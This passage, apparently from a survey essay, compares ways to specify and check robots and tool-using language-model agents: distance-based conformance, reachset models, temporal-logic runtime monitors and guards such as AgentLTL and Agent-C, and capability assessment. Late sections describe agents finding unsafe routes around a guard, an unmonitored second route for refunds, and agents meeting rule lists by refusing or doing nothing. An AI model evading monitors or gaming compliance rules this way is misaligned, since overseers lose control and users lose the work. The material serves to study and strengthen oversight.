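which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Two systems conform if every distribution of one has a counterpart in the other that is at most τ away in time and at most ε away in Hellinger distance.

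They tested this on a simulated platoon of five vehicles on a straight road. A human drives the first, and the others follow it using wireless messages about its speed and position. The input is the leader's acceleration and the output is the followers' acceleration. The researchers inserted 100 faults into the model, such as delays, noise, lost packets and swapped operators. They also edited correct outputs to contain spikes, oscillations or overshoots, 100 of each. They generated the test inputs by random choice and by two kinds of guided search. The baseline was Qin and colleagues' definition, with the distance summed over the whole run.

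| Faults | Test inputs | Detected, Hellinger | Detected, baseline | False alarms, Hellinger | False alarms, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the model | random | 71 | 70 | 0 | 5 |
| Changes to the model | simulated annealing | 81 | 77 | 0 | 6 |
| Changes to the model | genetic algorithm | 85 | 79 | 0 | 4 |
| Spikes | – | 82 | 65 | 0 | 0 |
| Oscillations | – | 88 | 88 | 0 | 0 |
| Overshoots | – | 60 | 56 | 0 | 0 |

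About 90 of every 100 changes were large enough to count as real faults. The baseline's published counts for simulated annealing add up to 110, so that row is less reliable. The largest difference is for spikes, which are brief and hardly affect a total over the whole run. The baseline's false alarms came mostly from small delays, which add up to a large total even when the signals have the same shape.

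Both weaknesses come from adding up the distance over time, which Qin and colleagues' definition does not require. If the distance were the largest gap at any moment, a tall spike would count in full. If it were the Skorokhod distance, a small delay would add little. So the experiment is good evidence against one choice of distance, but much weaker evidence against requiring a bound on the distance between runs. It also covers only one simulated system, with faults that the researchers inserted.

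Choosing ε is another difficulty. Araujo and colleagues took their tolerances from an earlier study in which experts allowed deviations of 1 second and 0.5 m/s². They set τ = 1 s and ε = 0.5, but a Hellinger distance has no unit, so 0.5 no longer means 0.5 m/s². Setting ε to 0.5 allows the averages of two bell curves of equal width to differ by about 2.4 standard deviations. If the reference varied as much as the robot, a robot whose stopping point varies by 1 cm would fail if it stopped 3 cm off target on average, while one whose stopping point varies by 20 cm would pass at 45 cm off.

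### Reachset conformance and safety proofs

To prove that a robot never enters a dangerous region, engineers need a model whose possible behaviour includes everything the robot might do, but they don't need a distance between signals. At each time step, a system's reachable set contains every output the system could have by then, given its starting state, its inputs and all possible disturbances. A model is reachset-conformant to a robot if, for every starting state and every sequence of inputs, the model's reachable set contains the robot's at every time step. If a conformant model's reachable set never touches the dangerous region, the robot cannot enter it.

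*Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (Tang and Althoff, 2024) describes this relation as both necessary and sufficient for carrying over safety properties. It is necessary because, if the robot could reach a point at a time when the model cannot, declaring that point dangerous at that time could make the model safe and the robot unsafe.

"Safety" here covers only where the robot can be at each time, because the reachable sets do not record which position led to which. Suppose the model robot goes either from the isolation ward to the laundry, or from the storeroom to the kitchen. A real robot that goes from the isolation ward to the kitchen at the same times is inside the model's reachable set at every step, but it breaks the rule "never go from the isolation ward to the kitchen", which the model obeys.

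To build such a model, engineers start with ordinary equations of motion, add bounded uncertainty, and calculate the smallest amount that makes the model's sets enclose all the measurements. Tang and Althoff did this for two robot arms that struck a rigid surface at different speeds. A model fitted to ten runs of the first arm, at 0.1 and 0.2 m/s, enclosed every measurement at three speeds in between. It did not enclose the measurements at 0.25 m/s, above the arm's normal working range, where the impact tilted the arm's mounting. Refitting the model with one added run at that speed was enough to enclose them.

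No finite number of runs can establish the relation itself. Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, note that engineers can check it for the samples they have but cannot prove it in general. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, replace the proof with a statistical guarantee. If the engineers fit n_params parameters to n_m runs, the expected probability that the model encloses a new run of the same kind is at least

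**1 − n_params / (n_m + 1).**

They tried the method on a car brake, using six runs under different temperatures and surface conditions. The resulting model also enclosed two runs they had held back. But with six uncertainty parameters and six runs, the formula guarantees at best 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. Reaching 95% would take 119 runs. They say a useful guarantee would need considerably more tests, with more varied inputs.

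One clear advantage of reachset conformance over ioco is that conforming parts always make a conforming whole. Lützow and colleagues prove this for components connected in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. Separate teams can therefore model a robot's motor and its steering, then join the models. The joined model is usually more cautious than one fitted to the whole machine, because it allows for combinations of errors that may never occur together.

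### Evidence from simulators and real robots

This view matters most in practice for the gap between the simulator and the real robot, because most learned robot policies train at least partly in a simulator. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, trained neural policies for a cart that balances a pole and for a four-rotor drone. They accepted a policy only if random tests in the simulator showed, with 99% confidence, that it would break a safety limit in at most 1% of cases. On the physical cart, without disturbances, their most robust policy settled in 1.2 to 1.7 seconds, while a conventional controller with a mathematical safety certificate took 19 seconds or more. When a large fan blew at the drone, the robust neural policy still followed its course, but the conventional controller failed.

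However, passing the simulator test was not enough. Policies from the first stage of training had also passed it, for a smaller range of starting conditions. One of them could not stabilise the cart, and neither of the two drone policies completed its course in a more detailed simulator. The certificate applied to the training simulator, and nobody had bounded how much that simulator differed from any other system.

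Safety and success can also transfer differently from simulation to a real robot. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), a wheeled indoor robot reached its goal in 61.1% of 18 real runs, a lower rate than in simulation. It had no collisions, because a verified program called a shield overrode dangerous movements. Without the shield, the success rate was the same, but the robot collided in 27.8% of runs. Eighteen runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15%, and the shield's guarantee depends on correctly calibrated sensors. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robots that handle objects, warns of the opposite case, in which a policy works as well on the real robot as in simulation but relies on a safety assumption that no longer holds.

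Researchers have proposed two remedies. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) replaces the single ε with a bound that depends on the robot's state and input. If the simulator is accurate in a corridor but poor on a ramp, only the ramp needs a large safety margin. The method in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) tests each new policy on data from the real environment. A poor simulator increases the testing effort but doesn't weaken the guarantee. The second approach seems safer when nobody has checked the robot's simulator, but it loses much of the intended benefit of conformance because the evidence has to come from the real system.

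### Applying tolerances to a user's two sentences

Tolerances and probabilities let a tester distinguish a late parcel from a missing one and a rare mistake from a constant one, which ioco cannot do.

But almost all of these relations compare two systems that produce the same kind of signal, and the nurse has only two sentences. Wang and colleagues explicitly exclude agreement between a system and a design specification. An engineer could turn the sentences into a reference by simulating a robot that obeys them. One benefit is that a robot that only ever reports failure would differ from a reference that delivers. But if the reference takes the east corridor, a robot that delivers every parcel correctly through the west corridor would fail because it is many metres away from the reference. The reference would add requirements that the nurse never wrote, and she would have to check them.

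Distance is also a poor guide to the meaning of her symbols. If the doors of wards A and B are three metres apart, a parcel just inside the wrong ward may be closer to the intended spot than a parcel in the far corner of the right one. Any position tolerance that accepts the parcel in the right ward will then also accept the one in the wrong ward.

Somebody also has to choose τ, ε and δ, and the verdict depends heavily on the choice. Araujo and colleagues, who relied on experts for the values, acknowledge that they would detect every fault they inserted if the margins were small enough and none if the margins were large enough. A nurse can probably say that a parcel may be five minutes late, but not which Hellinger distance is acceptable. A single δ is also too crude for her, because it treats a late box of gloves and critical medication in the wrong room as equally bad.

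Conformance suits her rules better if engineers use it only to connect their model to the robot. If she asks for at least 0.2 m between the robot and any bed, the engineers can prove 0.3 m for their model and show that the robot stays within 0.1 m of the model. They never need to show her ε. The same can work for !deliverA if its definition includes a margin, such as how far inside ward A the parcel lies. If the parcel is 0.3 m inside the ward in the model, the real parcel is at least 0.2 m inside. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about continuous signals, provides a way to calculate such margins for whole rules, including rules about timing. The engineers still need a model that delivers to the same wards as the robot. For a neural policy that reacts to camera images, such a model may be as hard to obtain as the proof.

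## The view that users should state rules and have each run checked

The nurse's diagram ruled out an unrequested delivery that she had never thought about, and a simulated reference robot would have committed her to a particular corridor. Researchers in logic and runtime verification would instead have her list rules and accept any behaviour that no rule excludes. A runtime monitor, a program that reads a trace as it grows, then checks each run against the rules. Its verdict covers only that run and gives no assurance about the next. The verdict therefore does not depend on the test hypothesis, and it stays correct if the manufacturer later replaces the policy.

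### Two rules in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds rules from statements that are true or false at each step of a trace, such as "the robot delivers to ward A at this step". It joins them with "and", "or" and "not" and with a few operators for time:

- **G p** (always): p is true now and at every later step.
- **F p** (eventually): p is true now or at some later step.
- **X p** (next): p is true at the next step.
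- **p U q** (until): q becomes true at some point, and p is true at every step before that.
- **p W q** (weak until): the same, except that q may never become true, and then p must stay true forever.

*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) uses only "next" and "until" as basic operators. F p is short for "true until p", and G p means that "not p" never happens.

The nurse could write these two rules for her robot:

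1. **¬deliverB W requestB**. The robot makes no delivery to ward B before ward B has asked for one.
2. **G (requestA → F (deliverA ∨ reportFailure))**. After every request from ward A, the robot eventually delivers to A or reports failure.

Rule 2 follows the looser reading of her original sentence and allows a delivery to ward B in between. Both rules also apply to traces that her diagram left undecided. For example, if somebody presses ?pause after ?requestA, the robot must still respond to ward A.

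### How a monitor reaches a verdict

The standard definition of LTL applies to infinite traces, but a monitor has only the finite part of a trace recorded so far. Amjad and colleagues use a version with three verdicts. A rule is true if every possible continuation of the trace would satisfy it, false if none would, and undecided otherwise.

One way to calculate the verdict is formula progression. After each event, the monitor rewrites every rule into the condition that the rest of the run must meet. Here is what happens when the robot answers a request from ward A and then takes an unrequested parcel to ward B:

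| Event | What rule 1 still requires | Verdict | What rule 2 still requires | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | no delivery to B before B asks | undecided | an answer to every request from A | undecided |
| ?requestA | unchanged | undecided | an answer to this request and to every later one | undecided |
| ?pause | unchanged | undecided | unchanged | undecided |
| !deliverA | unchanged | undecided | an answer to every later request | undecided |
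| !deliverB | no continuation can satisfy it | false | unchanged | undecided |

If the last event had been ?requestB, rule 1 would have become true, and the monitor could have stopped checking it.

The monitor has to keep the rewritten rules, not just their verdicts. Amjad and colleagues give the example "eventually a, or eventually not a". It is true before anything has happened, although each half on its own is undecided. Other pairs of undecided halves make an undecided whole, so the verdicts on the halves aren't enough to work out the verdict on the whole. They also gave a computer-checked proof that formula progression produces the right verdicts as long as the program is good enough at simplifying formulas. A programmer can instead turn the formula into a finite-state machine in advance. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) describes how to build one that reads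 the trace and outputs one of the three verdicts. For rule 1 this machine needs only three states: ward B has not asked yet, ward B has asked, and the robot has broken the rule.

A finite trace can refute "never", because a forbidden event cannot be undone, but it cannot confirm "never", because the event could still happen later. It can confirm "eventually" once the required event happens, but it cannot refute "eventually", because the event could still come. Rule 2 combines "always" with "eventually", and a finite trace can neither confirm nor refute it, so a robot that ignores ward A for a month still gets the verdict "undecided".

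A time limit helps here, as it does with silence under ioco. If the robot must answer within ten minutes, it has broken the rule once ten minutes pass without an answer. When runs have a definite end, the monitor can also decide at that point whether the rule was broken. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) takes this approach for software agents. A rule of the form "after every trigger, eventually a response" stays pending during the session and fails if the session ends without the response. A robot on continuous duty has no such end, but the nurse could use the end of each shift.

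### Signal temporal logic and robustness

Rules about distances and speeds need numerical limits and timing, which signal temporal logic (STL) expresses through conditions on measured values and a time interval on each operator. Suppose the nurse's rule is that the robot must stay at least 0.2 m from beds during the ten seconds it takes to pass one. If d is the distance to the nearest bed, the rule is **G_[0,10] (d ≥ 0.2)**.

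STL also gives each run a robustness value, which measures how clearly the run satisfied or broke the rule. Suppose the robot's four distance readings are 0.50, 0.35, 0.26 and 0.41 m. Subtracting the required 0.2 m leaves margins of 0.30, 0.15, 0.06 and 0.21 m. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) explains that the value for "always" is the smallest margin and the value for "eventually" is the largest. This rule uses "always", so the run's robustness is 0.06 m. A positive value means the run satisfied the rule, a negative value means the run broke it, and zero is inconclusive.

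*Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (2023) describes robustness as the amount of noise a signal can tolerate before the verdict changes. In this example, errors of less than 6 cm in the distance readings could not have turned the pass into a fail. A time version of robustness measures the effect of moving events earlier or later.

*Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) describes how a monitor can use these values before a run ends. The minimum cannot rise as more readings arrive, so after the reading of 0.26 m the final value can be at most 0.06 m.

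Robustness addresses one of the nurse's difficulties with tolerances. She never has to pick an ε for the distance between two signals, because the only number in the rule is her own 0.2 m.

### The F-16 study

Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, used an STL rule to supervise a learned policy that controls the throttle of a simulated F-16 fighter. In a 60-second run, the airspeed had to stay within 5% of its target for the last ten seconds. They compared three controllers:

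- The plain learned policy.
- The policy with a "rule-based" shield. Despite its name, this shield never evaluates the rule. It only limits how fast the throttle can move.
- The policy with a conformal shield. This one predicts the airspeed 0.6 seconds ahead and uses conformal prediction to put an error band around the prediction. It then looks for a throttle setting that keeps the robustness positive even in the worst case within the band. If there is none, it takes the setting with the highest worst-case value.

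Without disturbances, all three versions of the policy satisfied the rule in every run. Their average robustness was 0.044, so the largest error in the last ten seconds averaged about 0.6% of the target. The shields made the aircraft slower to respond. After the target dropped from 500 to 450 feet per second, the plain policy settled in 2.3 seconds, the version with the rate limiter in 4.7, and the version with the conformal shield in 6.3.

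Beirami and Islam then added disturbances such as sensor noise, delays, a cap on the throttle and a sudden change of target. The table gives the share of runs that satisfied the rule, out of 20 for each controller:

| Conditions | Rule | Plain policy | Rate limiter | Conformal shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | within 5% for the last 10 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mild stress | within 4% for the last 8 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
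| Moderate stress | within 3% for the last 6 s | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Strong stress | within 2% for the last 5 s | 60% | 75% | 95% |

The gap between 12 and 19 successful runs under strong stress is probably real, but the gap between the two shields, 15 runs against 19, could easily be due to chance. The rule became stricter as the disturbances grew stronger, so the table cannot show how much each contributed to the decline. The method does not guarantee the measured 95%, because the error band was meant to contain the true airspeed only 70% of the time and its calibration data came from undisturbed flights.

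Under strong stress, both shields had the same average robustness, 0.017, although one broke the rule in five runs and the other in one. Average robustness can hide failures, so an engineer who reports it should also report how often robustness was negative.

The simulation was simple. Only the airspeed and the engine's delayed response varied, while everything else about the aircraft stayed fixed.

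### AgentLTL and process mining

A robot's monitor needs an abstraction function to turn sensor values into symbols, but for a tool-using language-model agent, most of the symbols already exist. Such an agent is a language model that works in a loop: it calls a program, such as one that looks up an order or issues a refund, receives the result, and continues until it produces a final answer. The surrounding software can record every call.

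*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) treats each tool call as a typed event with four fields, and its rules can refer to any of them: the tool's name, arguments, result and position in the run. For example, the rule **G (search → F cite)** requires a citation after every search. A rule can also range over items that come up during the run, as in "the agent eventually closes every file it opens".

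This approach comes from conformance checking in process mining, where analysts compare a company's event logs with a model of how the work should go. Many of these models prescribe a workflow. In 2007, the DECLARE framework replaced the workflow with a list of temporal constraints on finite traces, and AgentLTL adapts this idea to tool calls.

Elkoussy and Perez give each rule a weight and calculate a compliance score:

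**C = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all rules).**

If the nurse gave rule 1 a weight of 3 and rule 2 a weight of 1, a run that broke only rule 1 would score 0.25 and a run that broke only rule 2 would score 0.75. Breaking a rule once lowers the score as much as breaking it a hundred times.

The program can use the same rules to stop a call before it happens. It adds the proposed call to the trace and blocks the call if some rule would then be impossible to satisfy, however the run continued. The program can check "eventually" rules only after the run ends, for the reason given above.

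Elkoussy and Perez wrote a benchmark of twelve kinds of procedure, with loops, branches and lists to work through. The procedures take between 2 and 50 calls to simple arithmetic tools. They ran seven models 360 times each in three settings. In the first, nothing intervened. In "block-and-warn", the program blocked a call that broke a rule and issued a warning, but let the call through if the model immediately repeated it. In "soft-block", the program ended the run after the model repeatedly broke the same rule.

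Block-and-warn raised the average score for five of the seven models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 0.60 to 0.87 and Gemma-4-31B from 0.79 to 0.96, while two models with high starting scores got slightly worse. Soft-block lowered the score for three models, probably because a run that ends early cannot recover. The models mostly failed by making calls in the wrong order, and much less often by choosing the wrong tool.

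Models with higher scores did not always answer correctly more often. Without intervention, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.74 and answered correctly in 94% of runs, while Qwen3-Next-80B scored 0.87 and answered correctly in 43%.

Elkoussy and Perez also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with the score as half of the reward. Its average compliance on the benchmark rose from 0.56 to 0.78, and its share of correct answers rose from 13% to 57%. On two kinds of procedure left out of training, the share of correct answers rose from 8% to 46%.

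We can learn little about coarse specifications from these results, however. A program generated the rules from a correct run of each task, and the rules specify the order, number and exact arguments of the calls. Writing such rules means describing the reference behaviour almost in full, a task the nurse was supposed to be spared. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that outside a benchmark, experts would have to write the rules.

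### Agent-C and enforcement during generation

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, check a tool call while the model is still generating it. Their system, Agent-C, has a small rule language with words such as Before and After. One rule for an online shop lets the agent look up an order only if it has already identified the customer by email and the order belongs to that customer. To check who owns the order, Agent-C can query the shop's database as well as the trace.

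A check goes like this:

1. The model generates the name of a tool and its arguments.
2. Agent-C adds this call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas.
3. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all hold together, looks for some continuation of the trace that satisfies every rule.
4. If there is one, the call goes ahead. If not, Agent-C discards the text back to the tool's name and the model generates again. With commercial models, which don't expose the necessary probabilities, it has to prompt the model again from the start.

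When the model produces a final answer instead of a call, Agent-C enforces After rules by having the solver check whether the run may end there. Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies with the rules, it still complies after any call Agent-C allows.

They tested the system on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with 115 cases for a shop and 50 for an airline. The baselines were an agent with no guard; DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call against a policy in plain English; and AgentSpec, which enforces hand-written rules with triggers and conditions. Here are the results for the open model Qwen3-32B:

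| | No guard | DynaGuard | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop: runs that kept the policy | 37.7% | 77.1% | 84.1% | 100% |
| Shop: tasks completed within the policy | 25.5% | 9.6% | 37.4% | 53.3% |
| Airline: runs that kept the policy | 35.3% | 69.4% | 79.3% | 100% |
| Airline: tasks completed within the policy | 17.3% | 17.0% | 38.7% | 35.8% |

Kamath and colleagues measured conformance against the same policies that Agent-C enforces, so the 100% figures show only that the enforcement works. The completion rates are more informative, since a guard could reach perfect conformance by blocking everything. Agent-C more than doubled them compared with no guard, although AgentSpec did slightly better on the airline tasks. The gains were smaller for stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 76.5% to 80.5% on the shop tasks and from 42.0% to 43.5% on the airline tasks, though the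 airline gain is within the margin of error. Across all the ordinary tasks, a run with Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 without a guard.

A guard that only blocks can leave an agent repeating the same forbidden call. The guard in *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore names a better call whenever it blocks one. It uses the LTL rules to work out in advance which calls would break a rule, now or unavoidably later, and which would bring the task closer to completion. A task counted as a success only if the agent got it right in all five runs. On one set of shop tasks, the open model Gemma 4 succeeded on 16% of tasks without a guard, 19% to 21% with three existing guards (including AgentSpec and DynaGuard), and 40% with MENTOR.

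### What the trace has to record

A monitor can only use what the trace records. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, ran an existing monitor on recorded agent runs from three public benchmarks. They found that the monitor's value depended as much on what the traces recorded as on what the rule language could express. The traces rarely included approvals and never included times. Without recorded approvals, a rule such as "no deletion without an earlier approval" flags almost every deletion, so a simple list of keywords would work as well.

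Ferrando (2026) states in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* that if two runs give a monitor the same observations but require different verdicts, no monitor limited to those observations can be right about both. For example, if the hospital's log leaves out ?requestB, no program reading the log can distinguish a requested delivery to ward B from an unrequested one.

The record should also separate attempts from completed actions. Suppose an agent must never request a refund without approval, and a guard blocks such a request. The attempt stays in the record, so the rule is violated from then on, and a guard that blocks whenever the rule is violated will refuse every later refund, even an approved one. Ferrando suggests judging each new request by the actions that took effect. He also shows that blocking prevents violations only if every action passes through the guard, the guard handles actions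 one at a time, it rejects every violating action, and rejected actions don't happen. An agent that has a second, unmonitored way to issue refunds fails the first condition.

### Rules that nobody listed

The main objection to this view is that a run can satisfy every rule and still go wrong. For example, neither of the nurse's rules forbids the robot from parking in front of a fire door.

An agent can often satisfy a list of rules most easily by doing nothing. Anand and colleagues discuss an agent that books business trips. One rule requires it to check the distance before booking, and another forbids flights for distances under 500 km. The agent can satisfy both by checking the distance and then stopping, so they added a rule that a booking must eventually succeed. Elkoussy and Perez had the same problem with a rule that every name, file path and number in a final answer must have appeared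 in some tool's output. A refusal contains none of these, so it passes. When they instructed the larger models more strictly to follow this rule, most of the improvement came from refusals.

Even a carefully written list of rules leaves much of what the user wants unspecified. With Agent-C, Qwen3-32B followed every rule in the shop tasks but failed to complete almost half of the tasks.

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and concluded that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce safety on LLM agents, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a run. In one of these studies, a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues warn that this finding comes from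 a single study and needs replication.

Defenders of the view reply that a user can add rules one at a time. Rule 1 has a gap of its own, since it is satisfied for good once ward B has made its first request, and the robot may then bring ward B unrequested parcels all day. A third rule closes the gap:

**G (deliverB → X (¬deliverB W requestB))**

After each delivery to ward B, the robot now has to wait for a new request before making another. The nurse can add this rule without changing the other two, whose monitors keep running as before. Changing her diagram was harder, since even one optional delivery required a second idle state. A new rule can only rule out runs that were acceptable, so a run that failed before will still fail. She can also check old runs against the new rule if the log recorded the events it refers to.

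Xiao and colleagues organise their system around this advantage. Each rule has its own checker, and the library of rules is separate from the agent, so an operator can use the library with a different model. They also check the library for conflicts, which become more likely as it grows. If one rule requires a delivery after every request from ward A and another forbids entering ward A during a quarantine, the robot cannot satisfy both when a request arrives during a permanent quarantine.

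The reply is convincing for mistakes that a ward can tolerate once. A nurse who finds a second box of gloves in the corridor can write the third rule that afternoon. But if the parcel was critical medication and went to the wrong room, the rule comes too late for that patient. To guarantee against such a failure, someone would have to think of the rule beforehand and prove that every possible run obeys it, which is much harder for a neural policy than checking one run.

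## The view that the agent should be described and the user should judge

The nurse could have written the missing rule before the first delivery if somebody had told her that the robot ignores the address labels on parcels. Researchers who hold the fourth view want a program to find out such things for the user. The program queries the agent, usually in a simulator, and describes what the agent can do, under which conditions and with what results, using only terms that the user has supplied. The user reads the description and decides whether the agent suits the job, so she doesn't need to write a full specification in advance.

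### The case for user-driven assessment

Designers cannot test a robot for tasks they don't know about, so Srivastava and Fainekos want assessment to start from the user's question of whether the robot is safe to use for a particular task in a particular building. In their hospital example, ward staff need to know whether medication could end up in the wrong room and whether they can rely on the robot to bring life-saving medication in an emergency.

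The ward could hire engineers to check its robot, but Srivastava and Fainekos doubt that this would work on a large scale. A driver whose car vibrates when braking can go to a local garage, because the mechanics there know many cars like it. But robots that adapt to their surroundings become different from one another. Verifying one robot for one ward's task would take a great deal of engineering, and little of that work would apply to the next robot.

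Srivastava and Verma, in *User-Driven Capability Assessment of Taskable AI Systems*, a 2025 tutorial, list four places where something can go wrong between a user's wish and the outcome:

1. What she writes down may not be what she wants.
2. The goal or reward function that the agent receives may not match what she wrote.
3. The agent's behaviour may not achieve that goal.
4. The real result may differ from what the agent computed.

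A tester who compares the robot's outputs with the nurse's two sentences can detect a mismatch at any of the last three points, but not at the first. A description could also help with the first, because it lets the nurse compare the robot's behaviour with what she wants rather than with what she wrote.

Srivastava and Fainekos also list runtime monitoring and methods for working out safety properties with the user among the things user-driven assessment needs, so they don't propose to give up rules.

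### How a program learns what the robot can do

*Asking the Right Questions* sets out the basic method. The program needs a simulator, the list of instructions the agent accepts, and the user's predicates. A predicate is a statement about objects that is true or false in any state, and each one comes with a function that calculates from the simulator's state whether it is true. The agent doesn't need access to the user's vocabulary.

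Suppose the hospital robot accepts the instruction deliver(parcel, ward), and the nurse supplies four predicates:

- carrying(parcel): the robot has the parcel on board.
- addressed(parcel, ward): the label on the parcel names this ward.
- in(parcel, ward): the parcel is in this ward.
- failureReported: the robot has reported a failure.

The program has to find the instruction's preconditions (what must hold before the robot can carry it out) and its effects (what changes afterwards). Beforehand, each predicate may have to be true, have to be false, or not matter. Afterwards, it may become true, become false, or stay as it was. That makes nine possibilities per predicate, so four predicates give 9⁴ = 6,561 candidate descriptions of this one instruction.

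The program narrows them down like this:

1. It picks one place in the description, such as "addressed" in the precondition, and two rival candidates that differ only there. In one, the label must name the ward. In the other, the label doesn't matter.
2. It looks for a query, meaning a starting state and a sequence of instructions for which the two candidates predict different results. A standard planning program can do this search, with the disagreement as its goal. Here the query could be: "The robot is carrying a parcel addressed to ward B. What happens if it runs deliver(parcel, ward A)?" The first candidate predicts that the robot cannot carry out the instruction, and the second that the parcel ends up in ward A.
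3. The robot runs the instructions in the simulator. The program records how many of them it completed and the state in which it stopped.
4. Suppose the parcel ends up in ward A. The program discards every candidate that requires a matching label, which removes 2,187 of the 6,561 at once.
5. It tests the remaining alternative, that the label must *not* name the ward, and then moves on to the other seven places.

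With eight places and two wrong alternatives at each, sixteen informative answers are enough. Some answers are not informative. If the robot cannot run the plan because of a condition the program hasn't discovered yet, the program can't rule out either candidate. It then has to look for a state in which the instruction works and find out which facts make the difference.

*Asking the Right Questions* proves that the process always ends and that every remaining candidate behaves exactly like the agent. The proof assumes that the agent's behaviour can be described exactly in the user's predicates.

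A program could also learn preconditions from old logs, without making any queries. But Srivastava and Verma point out that if every package in the records happens to be brown, the program may conclude that an agent can only unload brown packages. This kind of mistake would be worse in the hospital. Staff normally send parcels to the ward on the label, so the label and the ward always match in the logs. The program could then list a matching label as a precondition, and the nurse would believe that the robot checks labels. The query in step 2 creates the case missing from the logs, where the label and the ward differ.

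### A finished description

The basic method assumes that an instruction always has the same result in the same state. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) extends it to agents whose results vary. The program has the agent run each query several times (five in the experiments) and estimates the probability of each outcome from how often it occurred. In the paper's running example, a café robot can pick up an item if its arm is empty, it has charge, and it is where the item is. It succeeds 70% of the time, runs out of charge 20% of the time, and changes nothing the remaining 10%.

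For the hospital robot, the result might be:

| deliver(parcel, ward) | |
|---|---|
| Precondition | The robot is carrying the parcel. |
| Effect, 90% | The parcel is in the ward, and the robot is no longer carrying it. |
| Effect, 7% | The robot has reported failure and is still carrying the parcel. |
| Effect, 3% | The robot is no longer carrying the parcel, the parcel is not in the ward, and there is no failure report. |

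The nurse can see two problems here. The preconditions don't include the label, so the robot will take a parcel to whichever ward somebody enters, even if the label names another. She may accept this for gloves but not for medication. Also, three parcels in a hundred go missing without a report. She didn't have to foresee either problem, but she had to supply the predicates that make them visible.

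### Experiments from 2021 to 2023

In *Asking the Right Questions*, most of the test agents were models from ten domains of the International Planning Competition, which the researchers hid from their program. In two other tests, the agent reported its state as an image, and the researchers wrote an image classifier for each predicate. The program found the correct model in both image tests, and the researchers report the same for the planning domains. The table shows a selection. The middle column gives the number of places in a description that the program had to settle, two for each pairing of a predicate with an action.

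| Domain | Places to settle | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 30 | 17 |
| Blocksworld | 72 | 48 |
| Logistics | 216 | 68 |
| Rovers | 1,476 | 370 |
| Freecell | 2,000 | 535 |
| Sokoban (images) | 210 | 201 |
| Doors (images) | 40 | 252 |

In all ten planning domains, the program needed fewer queries than there were places to settle. Doors needed more than six queries per place, so the size of the vocabulary does not always predict how many queries are needed. The researchers also tried FAMA, an earlier program that learns from recorded runs. It sometimes came close to the right model sooner, but its accuracy kept rising and falling as more runs were added, which makes it hard to know when to stop.

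The method so far requires a list of the agent's instructions. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) presents a method that doesn't. As the agent solves random tasks, a program translates every state into the user's predicates and treats each change between translated states as a possible capability. It then completes the descriptions by querying whether the agent can get from one given state to another. In one test, the agent played a game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda* by pressing keys, and the program derived a capability that amounts to "defeat the monster": if the player is next to a living monster, the player can reach a state where the monster is defeated and its cell is empty.

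In four such games, agents that followed a fixed policy almost always needed more queries than agents that searched for a route each time. Many queries failed because the policy didn't pass through the states the program had chosen. A "no" from such an agent can therefore simply mean that it would have taken a different route, and the same would be true of a learned policy.

Verma and colleagues also tested whether people can use these descriptions. They recruited 108 people online and analysed the answers of 84. Of these, 41 had read what each key does and 43 had read descriptions of six learned capabilities. Everyone saw five pairs of pictures from the game and chose the sequence of keys or capabilities that leads from one picture to the other. The capability group was significantly faster on all five questions and gave more correct answers.

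This is fair evidence that people can reason with such descriptions, but a list of keys is a weak alternative to compare them with, because the same plan takes more steps in keys than in capabilities. The questions were also about how to reach a state rather than whether the agent was fit for a particular job, which is the decision this view leaves to the user.

Verma and colleagues tested their program on five simulated agents whose actions can have varying results: the café robot, a warehouse robot, a driver, a first responder and a lift controller. Their program learned from a single small problem with at most seven objects, and the resulting models stayed accurate on larger ones. On the four agents where a comparison was possible, it needed at most 4% of the samples that the rival program GLIB took to reach its best accuracy. It also finished sooner on all of these except the warehouse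 robot, which has only two capabilities.

The test agents in these three papers were planners, search programs and hand-written policies; none was a neural network. The method treats the agent as a black box, so one could also apply it to a neural policy. But the proofs assume that an exact description of the agent exists in the user's terms, which is much more plausible for a planner that already works with similar symbols.

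### Language models as assistants and as subjects

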